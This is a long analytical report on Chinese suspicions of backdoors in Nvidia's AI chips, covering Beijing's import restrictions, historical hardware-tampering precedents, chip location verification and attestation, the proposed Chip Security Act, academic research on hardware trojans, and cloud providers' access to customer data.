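The day after the summons, the commentator Meng Fanzhe published "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" and demanded "convincing security proofs", according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Meng posted the commentary, with a chatty video, on a social media account of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, whose commentaries convey the leadership's views. News organisations around the world reported that it had appeared in the newspaper itself, but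 David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, found that the paper had never printed it. Nor had Meng used the title the paper reserves for its authoritative commentators. Bandurski calls the post an "attack-dog tactic". It put pressure on Nvidia without committing China's leaders to the accusation.

On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said the H20 was not safe. It also made two complaints unrelated to security, that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it (The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*).

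In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice. He has a point. Washington keeps Huawei's equipment out of American telephone networks largely because of what Beijing could order the company to do, and has never had to publish proof of a backdoor to justify doing so.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons. In August it published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, stating that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that a hidden control would help hackers, because anyone who discovered it could use it and the chip's owner could not remove it. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the customer should not be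 driving.

Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted messages, but the government would have had access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the scheme undermined users' confidence. Nvidia also distinguished kill switches from features such as "find my phone", which are optional and controlled by the user.

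Nvidia aimed the "should not" at Washington, where some politicians and policy experts wanted such controls. So it was publicly opposing its own government's ideas as well as reassuring its Chinese customers. It also has a strong commercial reason not to build a backdoor, since it would lose customers everywhere if one were discovered. But a company that had built one would issue the same denial. The Clipper Chip may not reassure Beijing much either, because an American agency did design it to give the government access, although it did so openly.

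Nvidia can only speak for what it designs and sells. It cannot promise that nobody opens a server between the factory and the customer.

### From advice to import approvals

Beijing began by discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20 chip. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies in the weeks before 12 August 2025. The notices most strongly discouraged use of the H20 for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

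Companies took the advice seriously. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report that DW cites. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the three months to late October, or a few thousand chips at the usual price.

In September the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The newspaper also reported that officials had asked Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and had concluded that Chinese processors now matched or beat the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed into China.

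Reuters reported on 5 November 2025 that the Chinese government had ordered new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects one by one. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the order could affect many commercial operators too.

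When BIS opened H200 exports to case-by-case review in January 2026, Chinese customs officials told customs agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country, according to Reuters, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. But in May, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the H200 had still brought in no revenue from China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

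Beijing relented in July, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

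ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each, a tenth of their American allowance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Even the full 200,000 would not be a great deal of computing power, because a single large data centre can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. With a TPP of 15,800 for the H200 and 40,000 for a Blackwell chip:

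(200,000 × 15,800) ÷ (400,000 × 40,000) = about 0.2

The whole allowance would therefore equal about a fifth of one such data centre, and the 20,000 chips delivered about 2 per cent.

Chinese regulators said that companies could send the remaining chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. This may be of limited use. If ByteDance and Tencent each kept 90,000 H200s there, the chips would draw 126 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot power them.

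There is little sign that Beijing has relaxed its policy since August. Nvidia's forecast of 17 November, for the quarter that runs into January 2027, assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company evidently does not expect to regain the Chinese market soon, though the forecast does not rule out small deliveries. Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 per cent ($3.9 billion), and another 20,000 H200s at roughly $30,000 each would bring in only $600 million.

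### Intercepted routers, a Swiss cipher company and hidden trackers

Chinese officials who suspect American hardware can point to past actions by American agencies. The closest precedent for a tampered server comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. In an internal newsletter from June 2010, an NSA manager described how the agency intercepted servers and routers being shipped to its targets abroad. Staff took the packages to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the NSA once the equipment was running, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph shows people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter in 2014.

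This account is strong evidence because a manager wrote it for colleagues and had no reason to expect the public to read it. It also shows that an agency can tamper with equipment without the manufacturer's knowledge. Cisco denied taking part, and its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Barack Obama to complain. Nvidia could likewise be telling the truth about its chips even if an American agency had tampered with a particular server.

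But the NSA chose specific shipments for specific targets, so its method does not imply that every H20 contains a backdoor. Altering thousands of servers this way would be risky, since a buyer could take some apart and find the changes. The H200's detour through an American laboratory may still add to Chinese suspicions because it gives American agencies an opportunity to tamper with the chips, though nobody has shown that they have done so.

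The Swiss company Crypto AG is a precedent for a compromised manufacturer. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect messages to diplomats, soldiers and spies. In February 2020 *The Washington Post*, with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, revealed that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines' encryption weakened so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages much more easily. Germany left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

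The operation is unusually well documented for an intelligence operation. The reporters relied on the CIA's internal history of it and on recollections that German intelligence officials had compiled. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main points later in 2020.

Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned the company. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he did not know either. Sincere denials from a company's staff therefore prove little. The comparison with Nvidia is weak in other respects, because Nvidia's shares trade publicly and thousands of outside engineers study how its processors behave.

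China's foreign ministry has cited Crypto AG as proof of American hypocrisy, but neither China nor the Soviet Union was ever a customer of the company. Both distrusted Western encryption machines and so avoided the rigged ones that Crypto AG sold to American allies as well as rivals. A Chinese official may conclude that a country that builds its own products does not need to know whether American ones are compromised.

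The third precedent involves AI chips themselves. On 13 August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro with chips from Nvidia and AMD. Officials usually hid the trackers in the packaging, but one source described a 2024 shipment that also had trackers inside the servers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, accused Washington of turning the chip trade into a surveillance game.

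The trackers are less well documented than the other two cases because Reuters relied on anonymous sources. The report is still credible, since those sources included people with direct knowledge of the practice and others in the server trade. American prosecutors had also quoted a message in which one suspected smuggler warned another to look carefully for a tracker, though this shows only that smugglers feared trackers, not that trackers were used.

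A tracker in a box reports the box's location. It does not read the data that a chip processes or switch the chip off, and a company that bought its H20s lawfully would have been an unlikely target. Even so, the report appeared two weeks after the CAC raised the subject of tracking, and American officials had hidden devices in American servers, although they added them to the shipments and did not design them into the chips.

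### Has anyone found a backdoor?

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in an Nvidia AI chip. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has not disclosed what documents Nvidia gave it or what its experts concluded. Past cases show only that American agencies have been willing to compromise hardware.

The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that Nvidia's chips contain a backdoor. Chinese companies and universities have had the chips for years, and a Chinese researcher who found a backdoor would give Beijing an enormous propaganda victory. Sixteen months after the summons, nobody has presented evidence of one. But a well-hidden function might escape a search, and an intelligence service that found it might keep quiet to study it or feed it false information.

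The CAC asked about vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws that an attacker can exploit, as well as backdoors. Nvidia's products do have vulnerabilities. Two weeks before the summons, the security company Wiz disclosed a serious one in Nvidia software for running programs on shared servers. A customer renting part of a server could have used it to take over the whole machine. Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia, which released a fix. Almost all complex software has such flaws, so this one doesn't suggest bad intent, but a spy can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

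The CAC's claim about tracking technology has held up better than its suggestion of a backdoor. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can help locate chips. It is not a backdoor, because customers know about it and agree to use it, but it supports the claim that such tracking was feasible.

### Security, protection or bargaining

Beijing may fear that American chips are unsafe. It may also be using security as an excuse to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, or to gain an advantage in trade talks. It could have all of these motives at once, but they lead to different policies, so its actions since July 2025 give some idea of how much each has mattered.

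A government worried mainly about backdoors would first remove foreign chips from ministries, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, even if domestic chips were worse. The intelligence ministry's advice and the August notices fit this pattern. The order against the RTX Pro 6000D fits less well because it affected private companies' ordinary business. The CAC could reply that ByteDance and Alibaba hold data on hundreds of millions of people, which is a legitimate security concern.

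That reply is harder to reconcile with Beijing's treatment of the H200. Like the H20, the H200 is a Hopper-generation chip from Nvidia, a company under US jurisdiction. A backdoor in the basic Hopper design would probably be in both. Yet Beijing discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 and later let companies import the stronger H200. Keeping H200s in Hong Kong also does little to protect ByteDance's data, since its engineers would still send that data to the chips. It would reduce the number of foreign chips in mainland data centres, which would matter if Beijing mainly feared a kill switch.

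Protection of domestic industry explains these choices better. Huawei and its rivals could offer substitutes for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, so Beijing could exclude those Nvidia chips without losing much. It made exceptions for the H200, which had fewer domestic substitutes, particularly for training large models. The Straits Times reports that soaring demand for processors helped to persuade officials to allow the imports. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said that Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training capacity temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency. Asking each company how many chips it needs, and why, would do little to detect a backdoor, but it makes sense for a government that wants to fill a gap in supply without giving away the market.

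The rule for data centres, which spares some projects that are well under way, also suggests that Beijing wants to promote Chinese chips. A nearly finished data centre full of American chips would be at least as vulnerable as one that builders had just started, but replacing its chips would cost more. By sparing some of the advanced projects, Beijing could create demand for Chinese chips while wasting less money. This evidence isn't decisive, because a security agency might accept the same compromise on grounds of cost.

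Protecting Chinese chipmakers only partly explains Beijing's delay in admitting H200s. Huawei was struggling to meet its orders by early 2026, so a policy concerned only with its current sales could have admitted them months sooner. Beijing may also have wanted to convince investors and software developers that demand for Chinese chips would last. And it had reason to doubt that Washington would keep allowing H200 sales, because Washington had halted H20 sales without warning.

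The timing of China's actions is consistent with bargaining. The summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). In September, China's market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking competition law while the two governments were holding talks in Madrid, and the order against the RTX Pro 6000D became public two days later. Beijing also had a reason to make the H20 look worthless, since it would owe Washington nothing for a chip it did not want. American officials were presenting the chip's return as a concession, and China's commerce ministry denied having asked for it, according to Geopolitechs.

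Bargaining may have influenced when Beijing spoke up, but it does not explain why the import restrictions lasted. If Beijing had been using them chiefly as leverage, it should have relaxed them when it got a deal. Trump and Xi agreed on their truce on 30 October 2025, and six days later Reuters reported the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres. Beijing did admit some H200s in the months after the two presidents met in May 2026, but the reported reason was a shortage of computing power. It did not ease the restrictions further after their meetings in September and November.

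The wish to protect domestic chipmakers therefore explains most of Beijing's decisions since September 2025, while security best explains its earlier advice on government work. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a government that fears losing its chip supply, or having its chips disabled, has a security reason to want strong domestic chipmakers even if it has never found a backdoor. If Beijing stops approving H200 imports once Huawei can fill its orders, without any new finding about the chip's safety, that would suggest Beijing had allowed the H200 in because of the shortage, not because Nvidia had reassured it.

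## Whether a chip can be tracked, spied through or switched off

When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it cited tracking and remote shutdown together, but tracking a chip, shutting it down remotely and spying on the data inside it each require quite different engineering. A chip could have any one of these abilities without the other two.

### What each ability requires

An AI chip such as the H200 has no antenna and no internet connection of its own. It exchanges data with the server's main processor and with other AI chips, and a separate network card connects the server to outside networks. Any data leaving the chip therefore passes through equipment that the data centre's owner can monitor.

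A chip needs a network path out of the building and a way to identify itself to report its location. Somebody outside can estimate its position from how long it takes to reply, so the chip does not have to measure that itself. Ordinary software can do this, and the owner can see it running.

To leak data, a chip needs the same path out, along with a hidden function that picks the data and disguises the traffic. The amount it could leak depends on how much traffic the owner would overlook. Suppose a hidden function could send 1,000 bits a second without anyone noticing. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that the PLA laboratory wanted to run takes up 140 gigabytes, so leaking it would take:

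140 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 31.5 million seconds in a year = about 36 years

Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. A hidden channel that is too slow to be much use for stealing a model can therefore still work well for stealing a key that unlocks the company's other files.

To disable a chip remotely, an attacker needs a mechanism that stops it and a trigger, but the chip does not have to send anything out. The trigger could be a command sent over the network, a faulty update, an expiry date or a particular pattern in the data.

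Someone who wanted to add any of these functions could put it in the driver, the firmware or the circuits. The driver, software on the server's main processor that controls the AI chip, is the easiest to change because owners regularly install new versions. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip itself, starting and controlling it. The chip loads only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. This stops both hackers and the owner from replacing the firmware, but it doesn't protect a buyer from Nvidia, anyone who can compel Nvidia, or anyone who steals its signing key.

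A function built into a chip's circuits needs no update, and the owner cannot remove it. But someone has to add it before the factory makes the chip, usually without knowing who the buyer will be.

| Ability | What it needs | Effect of disconnecting the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Network path; secret key in the chip; software or firmware that replies | Prevents it |
| Leaking data | Network path; hidden function in the driver, firmware or circuits | Prevents it, unless someone carries the data out |
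| Being disabled | Trigger; mechanism in the driver, firmware or circuits | Blocks commands, but not a faulty update, an expiry date or a trigger hidden in data |

### Disconnecting a data centre

A buyer who distrusts American chips can run them without an internet connection and have staff carry in data and updates on drives. A military laboratory can work this way, but ByteDance cannot do so with the chips that serve its apps, because they have to respond to users' requests all day. ByteDance can instead put a gateway in front of those chips that passes only expected traffic, which makes leaks harder but does not rule them out.

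Disconnection protects less well against sabotage. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, probably reached the plant's isolated computers on removable drives. A chip that needed periodic licence renewals would also stop working sooner if it were offline, because it could not receive them.

A buyer can test whether chips are built to stop working after a set date by running some offline for a long time. Chinese institutions have in effect done this with A100s, which Washington restricted in 2022, and nobody has publicly reported that the chips stopped working. This is evidence against a general expiry date in those chips, but not against a switch that Washington was saving for a war.

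Owners who refuse all updates to avoid a malicious one also miss fixes for accidental flaws, such as the one Wiz found in Nvidia's server software.

### How remote attestation works

Anyone checking a chip's location has to know which chip is replying. Otherwise a smuggler could put a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for an AI chip in Shenzhen. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed statement that proves which chip sent it and what software that chip runs. The chip signs the statement with a secret key stored inside it. Others can check the signature with a matching public key, but they can't use that key to forge one.

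Nvidia described its version in May 2026. A program on the server requests measurements from the chip, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The chip signs them, and the program sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail. To prevent someone from replaying an old answer, a request can include a new random number that the chip must also sign.

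This check is more useful to Washington than to Beijing. A chip that passes is a genuine Nvidia chip running the firmware Nvidia intended. But the reference values also come from Nvidia, so the chip would still pass if Nvidia had put a backdoor in that firmware. A pass could reassure Chinese engineers only if they had read the source code and calculated the reference values themselves.

Owners of older chips might also be able to remove a location check that Nvidia added in an update by reinstalling the previous firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough, and that verification could require new chips.

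### Timing a reply from Singapore

Once a chip can identify itself, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, can estimate the chip's distance from how long it takes to reply. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in Washington, favoured this approach because it is harder to fake than satellite positioning, although much less precise.

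A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres, an area that includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. A reply from the island of Hainan in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replied by radio within 5 milliseconds would still have to be within 750 kilometres.

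A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is than a fast one. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip might be in Hainan, or in Singapore behind a congested network. Delay also depends on how direct the route is, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. The time the chip takes to sign its answer also makes it seem farther away.

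The method therefore works well for confirming that an honest customer's chip is near a landmark, but poorly for proving that someone has smuggled one. Combining the delays from several landmarks narrows the area, but not enough to tell neighbouring cities apart. Singapore and Johor Bahru, just across the Malaysian border, are about 25 kilometres apart, which adds only a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network congestion can hide a difference that small.

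Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and running a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little compared with the price of the chips. They report that a rudimentary version already works on H100s, but warn that somebody could take over a landmark, or use fast private connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. Fast connections can distort estimates based on ordinary internet speeds. A regulator can prevent this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light, but will then get more false alarms from honest customers with slow connections.

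The check also works only when the chip is installed and online. It cannot detect a theft from a warehouse, or locate a smuggled chip that someone runs offline. A missing reply can still be a useful clue if the regulator has a register of the chips that should reply.

Tech Policy Press objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The reply time is the same whoever rents the chip, so location checks can help against smuggling but do little to enforce the November rule on remote access.

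### What Nvidia's fleet software reports

Nvidia announced the software behind Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre owners. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. It reports the chips' temperature, power use, workload, memory errors and software versions to Nvidia. Nvidia says the agent can only read this information and cannot change how a chip works. Customers can check this because Nvidia has published the source code. Nvidia's documentation also describes an offline mode that writes the data to the customer's own files.

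When Nvidia announced the service, it said that its processors have no "hardware tracking technology". The software can estimate their location without such hardware, using the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as accurate as one based on an internet address, according to a Reuters report that PC Guide summarises.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a much weaker kind of location record. Customers themselves assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country, so a smuggler could choose the wrong one. Nvidia would have to rely on something better for government audits, but it has not disclosed its exact method, as the Russian news site SecurityLab noted on 2 December 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how hard that method is to fool.

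On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. The service covers just over 100,000 chips, about a quarter of what a single large data centre can hold. Nvidia has not said when owners of chips it has already sold must join.

Attestation through Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. The H200s that BIS licenses for China belong to the older Hopper generation, so the service can monitor them but cannot confirm their identity cryptographically. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the hardware, because the prototype works on H100s, which are also Hopper chips.

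The agent does not collect what people type into a model or a company's training data. But Nvidia keeps a year of workload and power readings by default, and these could reveal when a developer was training a large model and roughly how much computing power it used. A Chinese developer would have reason to worry, because a US agency might be able to obtain the records from Nvidia. Smugglers will not install the agent unless they have to, so to catch them Nvidia must compare the chips that report with the chips it has sold and ask about the missing ones.

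### The options in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Congress has not yet passed it.

The bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would direct the Commerce Secretary to study the possible methods and then, within a year of the law taking effect, require one for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The Secretary could choose different methods for different regions and companies.

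One option is to send inspectors to the data centre to check serial numbers and see whether the machines work, but inspectors are expensive and BIS has few of them. They can also be deceived. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants sent servers to China, then filled a data centre with non-working replicas and put the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. They recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs and look for signs of tampering with the labels.

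Another option is company attestation, in which a company vouches for the whereabouts of its chips. An American-owned operator would certify that it can account for all of them, and would have to show that it continuously controls their operation, repair and disposal. The Secretary could also accept statements from other companies judged reliable. Attestation would suit Microsoft in Malaysia better than a little-known Malaysian company, which might have to accept inspections or location signals instead.

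The bill names location signals as its third option and lets the Secretary approve other methods. Researchers at CSET compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, and asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and response-time checks met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks did. The simulations depend on assumptions about smugglers, but a result that holds across so many scenarios is fairly strong evidence about cost. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, to find out why a chip has not replied.

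The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

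Foster supports the bill and is recalling private conversations, so his account alone is weak evidence. But Nvidia now tells its customers to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Rough, country-level checks therefore seem feasible. The association's claim that the requirements are untested is better supported, because nobody has run a public trial of such a system against smugglers with billions of dollars at stake. Even if location signals proved impractical, exporters could comply through inspections or company attestation.

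The June text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, hardware changes, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But this does not necessarily forbid the Secretary from requiring them. The text also calls for the Secretary to keep studying ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and would allow stronger requirements later. A Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that Washington might start with location checks and go further.

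### How small a malicious circuit can be

These proposals are all public, but a backdoor would be secret. Researchers have been studying how easily someone could hide one in a chip's circuits since well before the dispute over Nvidia. In *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008), Samuel King and colleagues at the University of Illinois added 1,341 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a digital circuit, to a processor design with about 1.8 million. The extra gates let an attacker log in to the computer and take control of it.

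*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) describes how to weaken a random-number generator by altering the chemical treatment of some existing transistors, without adding any gates. The output still looks random, but an attacker who knows about the change can guess it much more easily. The transistors and wires keep their shape, so an ordinary visual inspection would miss the change. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could detect this kind of alteration.

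In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a working processor with a hidden circuit as small as a single gate. *A2* describes how the circuit slowly collected electric charge from a nearby wire. An unusual sequence of operations would build up enough charge to give the attacker full control. During normal use and ordinary tests, the charge would drain away.

These researchers had full access to the designs they altered. They proved that such changes are possible, but not that any government has made one in a commercial AI chip. Each country suspects the other of tampering with hardware. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on Super Micro's server boards. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has since publicly produced one of the chips.

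*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested how well imaging can find small changes in chips. One team secretly altered the design files of four chips in 40 places, so that the files no longer matched the finished chips. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope, compared the images with the files, and found 37 of the 40 differences.

That is an impressive result, but the four chips came from older generations of manufacturing, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. All three changes that the team missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, the most finely detailed of the four. TSMC makes the H200 with a 4-nanometre-class process, which packs its circuits much more tightly. The search also produced about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million small circuit blocks. At the same rate, a chip with a billion blocks would produce:

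500 ÷ 1,500,000 × 1,000,000,000 = about 330,000 false alarms

Engineers would have to examine each of them. X-rays can already resolve finer details. In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, published images of part of a modern processor at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. But their sample was only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and covering an H200 would take tens of millions of such samples.

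### Why a buyer can rarely prove that a function is absent

Puschner's team could recognise a change because it had the design files. Nvidia's Chinese customers do not have the files for the H200, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. They can compare several H200s and might find one that was altered during manufacture. But if Nvidia had built a hidden function into every chip, the chips would all match, and to find it engineers would have to work out what the chip's 80 billion transistors do.

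Taking a chip apart for imaging also destroys it, so the buyer never gets to use the chip that it has inspected. Suppose an intelligence agency altered 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000, and the buyer destroyed 100 at random. The chance that it would miss all ten is:

(1 − 10 ÷ 10,000)¹⁰⁰ = about 0.90

At roughly $30,000 a chip, the buyer would have spent $3 million and would still have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing.

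Running the chips and watching for odd behaviour does not rule out a hidden function either. If the function responds only to one particular 128-bit number, the buyer would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ numbers to trigger it. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10 billion billion years.

Real discoveries have also come late and been hard to interpret. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a chip that its manufacturer sold for military use. They called it a backdoor, while the manufacturer described it as an internal testing facility. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky found that hackers had used an undocumented hardware feature in Apple's iPhone chips to bypass the chips' memory protection. Outside researchers had missed the feature, although the iPhone is one of the most closely studied products in the world. Kaspersky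 thought engineers had probably included the feature for testing.

A buyer can protect itself better by limiting what a hidden function could do. Monitoring a data centre's outgoing traffic may catch a leak even if nobody can find the circuit that caused it. Having some chips made by another supplier would allow essential work to continue if the American ones stopped working. Both precautions cost money, but neither requires Nvidia's help. The second also gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei.

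### The argument over built-in controls

Supporters argue that location checks could allow the United States to export more chips. BIS has to restrict sales to whole countries because it cannot tell which buyers will divert the chips. The Center for AI Safety, an American group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says location verification would let BIS approve more exports and concentrate on smugglers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original version of the bill, mentions "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners as a prospect. The June text asks officials to recommend possible relaxations but does not promise any.

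Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He also complained that properly vetted customers already faced an extra layer of compliance, and worried about "vilifying an entire region".

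Nvidia and other opponents of building controls into chips argue that others can exploit a control built for one government. Something similar happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders got into Vodafone's telephone exchanges and turned on wiretapping functions that the manufacturer had included for lawful use by police. Vodafone had not been using the functions itself. The intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

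This is a strong argument against a kill switch. Someone who stole the means of activating it might shut down hospitals, banks and laboratories in many countries at once, including the United States if American chips had the same switch. The argument applies much less to a location check. A hacker who forged a reply could hide a smuggled chip, but could not read its data or stop it. Location checks still add some risk, because the agent is one more program that may contain flaws. The June text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. That record would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, because it could reveal where America's allies keep their AI chips.

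Built-in controls may also drive customers away. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. That probably depends on what customers can verify. A Malaysian company can read the source code of Nvidia's agent and see what the agent sends, but it cannot inspect a secret function in the firmware.

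Location checks might therefore help a Malaysian company get more chips, but they would do little for sales to China. When BIS licenses an H200 for a Chinese buyer, it already expects the chip to be in China and worries that the PLA will use it. Confirming that the chip is in the right building in Beijing would not rule that out. To control how the buyer uses the chip, Washington would need something more intrusive. Foster, who wanted in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, says he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip can connect.

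## Who can read data handled by the other country's companies

A company that rents a server has reason to worry about its data even if the chips contain no hidden circuits. The provider installs the software, repairs the machines and keeps the logs, so its staff can often read what customers store there. How much data a government can demand from the provider depends on what the staff can read and which laws bind the provider.

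### What a provider can see

Cloud companies normally encrypt stored files, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. The provider usually holds that key, so encryption protects the files from someone who steals a disk, but not from the provider or anyone who can compel it to hand them over. If the customer keeps the only key, the provider can hand over only scrambled data. Encryption does not hide account details and connection records (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026), so the provider would still know who the customer is and when they connected.

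Users of a hosted AI model cannot keep their prompts encrypted throughout, because the provider's machines have to process the text to answer it. Providers often store the prompts afterwards. OpenAI normally keeps those that companies send through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Courts can override such limits. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the company had to do so until September.

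Copies of prompts can also end up in logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz warned the company.

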